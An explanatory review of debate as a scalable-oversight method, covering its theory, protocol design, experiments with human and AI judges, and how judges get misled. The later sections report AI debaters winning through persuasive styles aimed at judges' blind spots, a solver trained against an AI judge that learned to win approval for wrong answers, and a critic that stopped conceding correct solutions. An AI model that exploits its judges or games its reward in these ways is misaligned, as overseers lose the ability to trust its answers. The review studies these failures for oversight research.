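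In one example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice lists every study and explains why the review should include it or leave it out. Suppose Alice leaves one out because its methods are clearly flawed, and predicts that 75% of people would agree. Bob disputes this, so human raters look at only that study. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

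The protocol guarantees that the honest debater needs only a little more computing than working through the problem takes, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing. It also guarantees that the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. When people's judgements vary, as in the caffeine example, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

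This guarantee also requires that small shifts in human opinion have only a limited effect on the final answer. The number of human judgements needed does not grow, but it can still be very large. If a shift in opinion can change the final answer by no more than the size of the shift, the published rules require about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgements scales, but nobody could run the protocol with those figures.

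It makes three further assumptions:

- A person could have checked the whole argument, given enough time.
- The debaters can predict very accurately what people would say about each step.
- Human judgement is right when the protocol consults it. The paper leaves open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

The need to write everything out also seriously limits debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may use shortcuts it learned in training, while a version that people could check might be too long to write. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 large steps, each of which would take 1,000 human-sized steps to explain. The full argument has a million steps. Alice could instead list the 1,000 large steps, let Bob choose one, and explain only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if neither debater knows which large step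 is wrong, Bob cannot make a good choice, and the debate is open to obfuscation again.

### Rewarding well-placed doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the less demanding kind of debate by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, not find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

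In the 1,000-step argument about the patient's heart, Bob could give every step a 99.9% probability of being true. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all 1,000 steps are true is only about 37%, so the conclusion looks doubtful. To defend it, Alice has to show that one of Bob's figures is clearly wrong, but she cannot, because she does not know where the flaw is either.

The paper compares this with reviewing computer code. A reviewer often cannot find a bug but can tell where one is likely, and can ask the programmer for tests. Enough tests can make the code credible even if the reviewer does not fully trust any single test.

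The paper proves two main results. First, an honest prover can win if it can break the problem into solvable subclaims in a stable way, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not have a large effect on the conclusion. Second, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computing, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. An earlier version defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the paper's authors found the mistake, and a version dated July 2026 contains the corrected definition.

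The protocol also rejects some true conclusions. Bob's 99.9% would defeat even a sound argument that needed all 1,000 steps, because the judge could not tell 99.9% from certainty. An argument that needed only 900 of the steps would survive, since Bob's figures imply that only about one step is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these rejections reasonable, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on a long series of exact judgements. Accepting nothing is usually safer for the patient than accepting a mistake, but a debate that keeps rejecting sound advice would not help her much.

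The second guarantee also assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy, since the proof constructs a good Bob only after fixing Alice. The proof does not establish whether training would produce such a Bob. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol for the same class of problems. It connects stability to fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of roughly how many separate changes to the input could each reverse the answer.

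### How little the judge has to read

Human attention is scarce, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. This measure counts only what the judge reads, so the debaters may write far more.

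Suppose a calculation consists of 1,048,576 operations, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that operation, because 20 bits are enough to number all of them. She then reads three more, the two inputs and the result, and checks whether the result follows. She reads 23 bits in all, and doubling the size of the calculation would add only one.

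The main theorem covers every kind of question that a reasonably short debate with a limited judge can settle. For each kind, some debate settles the question while the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. She cannot do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, she needs to read about 20 bits, and reading bits at random barely reduces the number.

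This is encouraging for a judge with little time, but reading 20 bits is not equivalent to reading 20 sentences of a medical debate. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong operation and the problem of obfuscated arguments does not arise. It also assumes that the judge never misreads a bit. The open questions listed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues include debaters with limited computing power and tests with real language models.

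### Choosing the rules

Someone who wants to run a debate has to settle several details that the theorems mostly leave open.

Alternating turns let each debater answer what the other has just said, but they can favour whoever speaks second. In the digit experiment, when the liar did not have to commit to an answer, the honest debater won 81.5% of the six-pixel games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had the debaters speak simultaneously because an earlier experiment had found that judges favoured the second speaker. They also showed the arguments in both orders. With simultaneous turns, though, debaters must wait until the next round to answer each other, and Irving and colleagues suspect that good strategies would be harder to learn.

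An organiser can assign the two sides or let the debaters choose. Assigning sides guarantees that somebody defends each answer, and it lets researchers test whether the honest side wins. But one debater then has to argue for something false. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one system proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it. This seems closer to what a patient would want from a second opinion. But if both systems make the same mistake, the judge will hear no objection to it.

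Verified quotations give the judge evidence that neither debater can invent. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal cannot be a lie, since nobody can usefully argue about a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. If Alice quotes a treatment guideline, a program can check that the words appear in it, but Alice can still leave out the next sentence. In the digit experiment, every revealed pixel was genuine, but liars still often persuaded the judge that a 4 was a 9.

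Debates need to be long enough to reach a step the judge can check. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If it is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate was too short. They would also let a debater win by arguing well that the question cannot be settled within the length limit. Short statements are easier to read and leave less room for manipulation. Carro and colleagues, whose human judges became more accurate, allowed three turns of up to 100 words each.

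More rounds of debate do not always help. Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and found no measurable change when they removed the rebuttals. A single critique brought most of the benefit. They did not test whether rebuttals are useful for training. The results are some evidence against the idea that long exchanges gradually expose a lie, but in these tasks the judge could already see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

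Questions from the judge can clear up a word she has misunderstood or stop a debater from avoiding the point. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found that such questions had no significant effect on accuracy, but their judge was an AI model, and a layperson may need explanations more. The judge's questions could also show the debaters what she finds persuasive.

Barnes and Christiano let the debaters question earlier copies of each other. The organisers save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. If Alice later changes the meaning of a word, Bob can ask her earlier copy what the word meant. That copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot choose the definition that now helps Alice most. This works only for AI systems, because a person such as Dr. Weiss cannot be copied.

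The scoring rule needs care when the debaters give probabilities. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, an honest debater says a claim is 98% likely and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the prize goes to whoever came closer to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano recommend a rule that penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that the honest figure scores higher on average.

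### What a safety case would still assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one in which debate training helps make an AI system honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, this safety case needs debate to provide a trustworthy reward signal. It also depends on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

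A reward signal is trustworthy when judges reward correct answers reliably enough for training to favour honesty. If debaters can win by exploiting a judge's errors, they will learn to do that instead.

Convergence means that training reaches the strategies the theorems describe, or gets close enough. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They note that programs trained by self-play have become very strong at Go and chess, but they know of no theory that explains why such training should converge.

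Exploration matters because training can reward only behaviour that the system tries. If a debater never gives an honest answer to some kind of question, or never raises a particular objection, it cannot learn from the judge's verdicts that doing so would have won.

Debate assumes that dishonest debaters cannot regularly win with obfuscated arguments, which contain flaws that nobody can find. Prover-estimator debate partly supports this assumption, but it requires stable arguments, and it is unclear how many medical or scientific questions have them.

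## How accurate lay judges are after a debate

Since 2022, several groups of researchers have measured how often the true answer wins when ordinary people judge a debate, something theorems cannot show. The judges read arguments for two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and pick one. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people usually get AI advice this way, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But the experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and few real advisers are that bad, so consultancy is a harsh version of the patient's conversation with her chatbot. Forcing the consultant to argue for falsehoods also makes debate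 look better by comparison, so Elasky and colleagues did not do it.

### Debates with the text in view

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, and to support each argument with one to three excerpts from the text. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could search the full text on the screen but didn't have time to read it all.

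Excerpts from the story helped the workers, but adding arguments did not help further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. They were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer. In a later survey, almost a quarter of the workers who replied said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

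The writers had not answered each other, which might have been the problem. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. Its 16 carefully chosen judges had five minutes per judgement and could abstain. Judges who saw arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With excerpts alone, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the payments to favour abstaining, the two conditions gave almost the same results. None of the differences was significant.

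These judges already had the evidence in front of them, so time spent on an argument left less time to search the story. The patient's position is different because she cannot read her tracing.

### Hiding the text from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. Two debaters had the full text, while the judge saw only the parts they quoted (an information asymmetry). The judge's screen highlighted genuine quotations. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations.

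After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Her score was

$$\log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities. The charge means that a judge who had put 80% on the right answer would gain from another round only if it raised that figure to about 83%.

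Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a significant difference, even though debates were shorter than consultancies and used only 61% as much quoted text. Debate probably helped because an opponent could quote the passages that the other side left out. In consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

In 46% of the errors judges made after a debate, the honest debater had missed a good argument or quotation, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer such mistakes, and better consultants to hide evidence more effectively. That is plausible, but they found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued instead of people.

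Their judges were hardly typical laypeople either. All 19 participants worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debating team, and six belonged to the research team. They learned the right answer after every session, so they could correct their habits, whereas a patient judging her first debate has had no such practice.

Later experiments replaced the human debaters with AI systems. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in a reading experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), who also hid the text from the judges. According to Carro and colleagues, judges in that experiment did better when the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Persuasive consultants, however, seem to make judges less accurate. In a 2024 comparison described in *Confirmation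 bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were right less often as a result.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still works without a hidden text. They used weaker AI models as judges and added mathematics, coding, logic and image questions to the reading task. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with answering without help, debate made judges clearly more accurate only on the reading questions with a hidden text, and the results on the other tasks were mixed.

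The patient's case falls between these conditions. A treatment guideline is like the hidden story, because a debater can quote the decisive sentence and the patient can understand it, but no quotation can show her how to read the tracing.

### Judges with opposed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges who already held strong views. Few people have an opinion about a science fiction story they have not read, so they used 121 factual claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played both debaters, or the single consultant, and could cite relevant sources. Each judge said whether a claim was true, followed three rounds of argument with a chance to ask questions, and answered again. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after.

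| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 5 points |

The lead was significant overall and among mainstream judges, but not among sceptics. The difference between the two groups' leads was not significant, so debate may not have helped one group more than the other. They also started out about equally accurate. A general outlook on the pandemic is not enough to judge a narrow claim correctly. Someone who trusts masks, for example, might easily be wrong about whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

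Consultancy lowered accuracy when the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. It fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall and from 65.5% to 52.6% among mainstream judges, although it rose among sceptics. From the study's counts, judges seem to have given in too easily in these sessions. They switched to the consultant's side in about 133 of 223 sessions, including 75% of those where the consultant was right and 51% of those where the consultant was wrong. Rahman and colleagues suggest instead that disagreement often made judges resist.

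The judges were usually right at the start, so most of the consultants who disagreed with them were wrong. Judges switched from a wrong answer to a correct one 62 times and from a correct answer to a wrong one 71 times. Mainstream judges gave up 46 of the 76 correct answers that a consultant argued against. A patient who has good reason to think her heartbeat is harmless takes the same risk if she lets one persuasive adviser change her mind.

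Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score.

### Unfamiliar science and a stronger debater

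The 896 judgements in the Covid-19 study came from only 68 people, who may have learned from one session to the next. Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single session and analysed the answers of 507 people. They used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, as debater and consultant.

They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Each pair belongs to a broader question, in this case whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no hidden text to quote.

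Each session had five steps:

1. The participant answered the broad question, which showed whether their general belief was right or wrong.
2. They chose one of the two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a finished debate, or talked with a consultant whom they could question.
4. They answered a simple question to show that they had paid attention.
5. They chose a statement again and gave their new confidence.

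Some participants then discussed the question with other people or with AI models. In one group, the last step used a different statement on the same topic, to test whether what people had learned would carry over. The table compares accuracy before the debate or consultancy with accuracy after it, but before any discussion. The groups add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than Carro and colleagues report.

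| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Carro and colleagues' main finding is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, adjusted for the number of tests they ran). The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the debate had made no difference. No other group in the table improved significantly by that standard.

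### Comparing the final answers

The debate group started below chance, which makes its gain look larger than it should. Of its 92 members, 38 were right at first and 53 were right afterwards, while tossing coins would have given about 46 right answers. Luck could explain the difference between 53 and 46 (p is about 0.18), and the 95% confidence interval for the group's final accuracy runs from 47% to 67%.

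The final accuracies of the debate and consultancy groups, 57.6% and 48.8%, do not differ significantly either. The gap is 8.9 points, with p about 0.25 and a 95% interval from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The difference in gains is larger, at 18.8 points, because the debate group started 10 points lower. Its accuracy rose by 16.3 points, while the consultancy group's fell by 2.5.

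The right general belief was also more common in the consultancy group (60%) than in the debate group (51%). Giving equal weight to people with and without that belief widens the final gap to 11 points, which is still not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.14).

Changes of mind provide better evidence for debate. In the debate group, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. More people in this group started out wrong than right, so rates are a fairer comparison. Debate changed the minds of 35% of the people who were wrong and 11% of those who were right, a significant difference. Consultancy changed the minds of 41% of the people who were wrong and 44% of those who were right.

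If the debate group had started at 50% and changed its answers at the same rates, it would have finished at about 62%. The low start therefore exaggerated the gain but lowered the final score.

In three groups, people read a debate about the statement they had to judge and had not yet discussed it. The combined accuracy of these 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly above chance (p is about 0.002). That accuracy is not significantly above the consultancy group's 48.8% (p is about 0.11), but that group had only 80 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The evidence for preferring debate to a single adviser comes mainly from Michael and colleagues and from Rahman and colleagues. Carro and colleagues add good evidence that reading a debate makes laypeople somewhat more accurate than they were before.

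In the group of 92, accuracy rose after the debate from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the right one. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. People with the wrong general belief gained more, but they were still less accurate than if they had guessed at random.

### Confidence

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. An unopposed consultant can evidently make people more confident without making them more accurate.

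Confidence after a debate was more informative. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate group with the people who later discussed their answers with each other, and 61.3% of these judges were right. Accuracy was 74.0% among those who put their confidence at 75 or more, and 75.0% among those at 85 or more. Only 27.6% of judges were at 85 or more, so the rest must have been right about 56% of the time. A layperson who is still unsure after a debate has therefore probably learned very little about which answer is right.

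People who were less confident before a debate seemed to gain about four points more from it, but the difference was not significant. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who started with confidence below 40% were right in 76.7% of cases after debates and 56.4% after consultancies, a significant gap.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues got some of their best results by combining judges' answers. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but had never met, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant with both methods (p = 0.028).

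These groups also began below chance, but the evidence that they ended above it is stronger. A confidence-weighted vote was right in 47 of 72 groups, compared with 36 expected from guessing (p of about 0.01, before any adjustment for multiple tests). Weighting by confidence may add little, though, because it was right in only two more groups than a simple majority vote.

The gain from voting is about what arithmetic predicts. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 63% of the time. Voting helps because the average reader of a debate is right slightly more often than not. It backfires when most voters start from the same false belief. Groups in which most members had the wrong general belief improved greatly after the debate, but their weighted vote was still right only 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% in the other groups.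 A patient who asks three relatives to read a debate about her heart would therefore do better not to choose three who all distrust the same doctor.

Talking did not make people more accurate. Among people who discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Others read and joined an exchange between two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a statistically significant change, and their confidence also rose. On these results, the relatives should write down their answers before they talk to each other.

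### AI systems as judges

Developers would like AI models to do most of the judging, because human attention is scarce. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates. The table shows how accurate each model was when not told to hold a particular belief.

| AI judge | Before | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
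| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second, so position apparently influenced its choices. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect in the conditions where the researchers compared the two orders.

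In other tests, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4's stayed about the same. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief may be following its instructions.

Panels of AI judges also had trouble. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of seven drawn from different models and given different personas showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the earlier warning that agreement between similar models adds little evidence.

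Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, so they had less to gain. Kenton and colleagues' results fit that explanation. But AI judges sometimes do better than people. In Rahman and colleagues' Covid-19 experiment, models that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people.

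The table also shows that GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before it read anything, while people who had read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 were right less than 60% of the time. Participants would have done much better to ask GPT-5.2 and believe its answer. That is a good policy only on questions where somebody has established that the model is reliable, which the answer key made possible here. Debate is meant for questions without an answer key. Still, a patient who has tested a chatbot on questions like hers and found it right nine times out of ten should not replace its answer with her own verdict on a debate.

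### What a verdict is worth

Suppose the patient is 70% confident that her heartbeat is harmless. Her sister, who knows no cardiology, reads a debate between two AI systems and decides that it is dangerous. How far the patient should move depends on the likelihood ratio of her sister's verdict. If a judge is right with probability a whichever answer is true, the ratio is

$$\frac{a}{1-a}$$

With the 57.6% from Carro and colleagues' debate group, this ratio is 0.576/0.424, or about 1.36. The patient's odds on "harmless" were 7 to 3, or 2.33. Dividing by 1.36 gives 1.72, so her confidence falls from 70% to about 63%, and she should still think her heartbeat is probably harmless.

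| Whose verdict | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | 70% confidence in the other answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person after consultancy (Carro and colleagues) | 48.8% | 0.95 | 71% |
| One person after a debate (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | 1.4 | 63% |
| Three people, weighted vote (Carro and colleagues) | 65.3% | 1.9 | 55% |
| One person after a Covid-19 debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70.1% | 2.3 | 50% |
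| One person at least 75% confident after a debate (Carro and colleagues) | 74.0% | 2.8 | 45% |
| One practised judge, human debaters, hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 5.3 | 31% |

Only the last two verdicts would make the patient think the other answer more likely. The figures are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 57.6% corresponds to ratios between 0.9 and 2.0, so such a verdict could be worthless or could double the odds that the answer it favours is right.

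The formula assumes that judges make both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose warnings persuade them more easily than reassurance does, so they recognise 85% of dangerous heartbeats but only 30% of harmless ones. On an even mixture of cases they would still be right about 57.6% of the time. But a verdict of "harmless" would be stronger evidence than one of "dangerous", because it goes against their usual leaning. Its ratio would be 0.30/0.15, or 2, compared with 0.85/0.70, or 1.2, for "dangerous".

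A judge's verdict also reflects what they believed before the debate. If the sister has always thought the heartbeat dangerous, the debate may not have affected her answer, and the patient may already have taken her opinion into account. Her verdict would be more informative if she had started out thinking the heartbeat harmless. Across the three groups of people who read a debate about the statement they were judging, 35% of those with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 16% of those with the right answer. The ratio of these rates is about 2.2, so the sister's change of mind would lower the patient's confidence that the heartbeat is harmless from 70% to about 52%. In the consultancy group the ratio is 0.93, so a change of mind after hearing only one adviser should not change the patient's confidence.

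## How debate judges are misled and what protects them

In most debate experiments, nobody trained the debaters to win. Once a developer rewards them for favourable verdicts, they can learn to win by exploiting the judge's predictable mistakes instead of by being right. Researchers call this judge exploitation, or judge hacking. Unlike with an obfuscated argument, the opponent may point out the exact flaw and the judge may still not recognise it.

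### Styles that shift verdicts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much a style of arguing can sway human judges. They took four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not add any. The judges, who had not read the story, saw three speeches from each side: an account of the events, an argument and a rebuttal.

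The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to the facts that the judge read first.
- Verbosity: the debater uses far more words and detail than the point needs.
- Fallacy: the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: the debater uses legal or forensic language that adds nothing.

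Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The culprit's accuser and the rival's accuser used the styles equally often, so the shift measures persuasion, not accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 58.6% of the people who read a debate were right. If the same shift applied there, and only the wrong side used such a style, accuracy would fall to 50%.

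The effect depended on which speaker used the styles. The first speaker won 70.8% of the untouched debates, 66.9% of the debates in which it used one of the styles, and 49.7% of those in which the second speaker did. The styles therefore raised the second speaker's win rate by about 21 percentage points but did not raise the first speaker's. Only 72 people judged the untouched debates, so chance may explain some of this difference.

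No single style had a significant effect. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and the experiment could not show that they differed. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded partly to that.

Liu and colleagues also used AI judges to select the debates, keeping a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of ordinary jargon. But training would also select for whatever persuades judges, so a trained debater might sway them at least as much.

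I think a more serious problem is that the other side's speeches stayed the same, so its rebuttal addressed the original argument instead of the rewritten one. A real opponent could have told the judge that the jargon added nothing or that the reasoning was faulty. The experiment shows that people respond to these styles while reading a debate, but it didn't test whether an opponent could counter them.

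The judges were also right only about 52% of the time, and 51% in the debates where no speech had been rewritten. Arguing for the true answer gave debaters no advantage there, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of such an advantage a manipulative style would remove.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first, but each story always used the same speaking order, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories. Differences in difficulty between the stories could produce the gap, since accuracy among people who explained their verdicts ranged from 29% on the hardest story to 72% on the easiest.

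### Predictable mistakes and juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris explains that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

Suppose two judges each assess 98% of the single steps in an argument correctly. The first makes mistakes at random. The second always misjudges one kind of step, perhaps because he confuses the chance that a dangerous heartbeat triggers a warning with the chance that a warning means danger. They would be expected to score the same on a test of randomly chosen steps. But a dishonest debater whose argument comes down to one false step can fool the first judge only 2% of the time, while she can fool the second every time if she can make the false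 step the kind he misjudges. Repeating the debate would correct the first judge's mistakes but not the second's.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, treats this as an open problem. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human judgements.

Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but can amplify errors that the jurors share. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which each judge is right 70% of the time on average. In the first two rows, that 70% applies to every question. In the rest of the table, each judge has a blind spot that covers a third of all questions, and is right 30% of the time inside it and 90% of the time outside it.

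| Jury of three | Each judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 70% | 78% |
| Identical mistakes | 70% | 70% |
| Shared blind spot, ordinary mix of questions | 70% | 72% |
| Shared blind spot, debater always aims at it | 30% | 22% |
| Different blind spots, debater aims at one judge's | 30%, 90% and 90% | 86% |

When a debater targets a blind spot that all three judges share, their vote is right less often than a single judge would be. A jury of seven with the same blind spot would be right only 13% of the time. If the three judges have different blind spots, the other two can usually outvote the mistaken one.

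It is hard to assemble a varied panel of AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the correlation between AI jurors' errors, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err together. On one test, the correlation among copies of a single model was between 0.66 and 0.71 for one family of models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for another. At 0.7, three judges who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority only about 70.4% of the time, if their errors follow the study's statistical model. When all jurors worked from the same instructions, juries that mixed families also did worse than independent judges would have.

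Discussion can make AI judges even more alike. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. Minority judges in these uniform panels gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In varied panels of seven, they gave up wrong answers more often, but these panels combined different models with different personas, so either difference could explain the improvement.

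### Training debaters against an AI judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when a model trains against a fixed judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's approval serves as the reward. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its final answers were correct. They used an answer key only to measure the results.

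In one version of the training, the judge read only the solution. In another, the model also played a critic who argued against the solution before the judge decided. The critic gained whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost.

Without a critic, the solver learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, so approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

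The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic did not become honest, though. In one version of its instructions, it was told to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for defeating the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything. Incentives also overrode dishonest instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win.

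Knowing the truth was not enough for a critic to convince the judge either. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the true verdict. This fits Levy's worry about prepared advocates.

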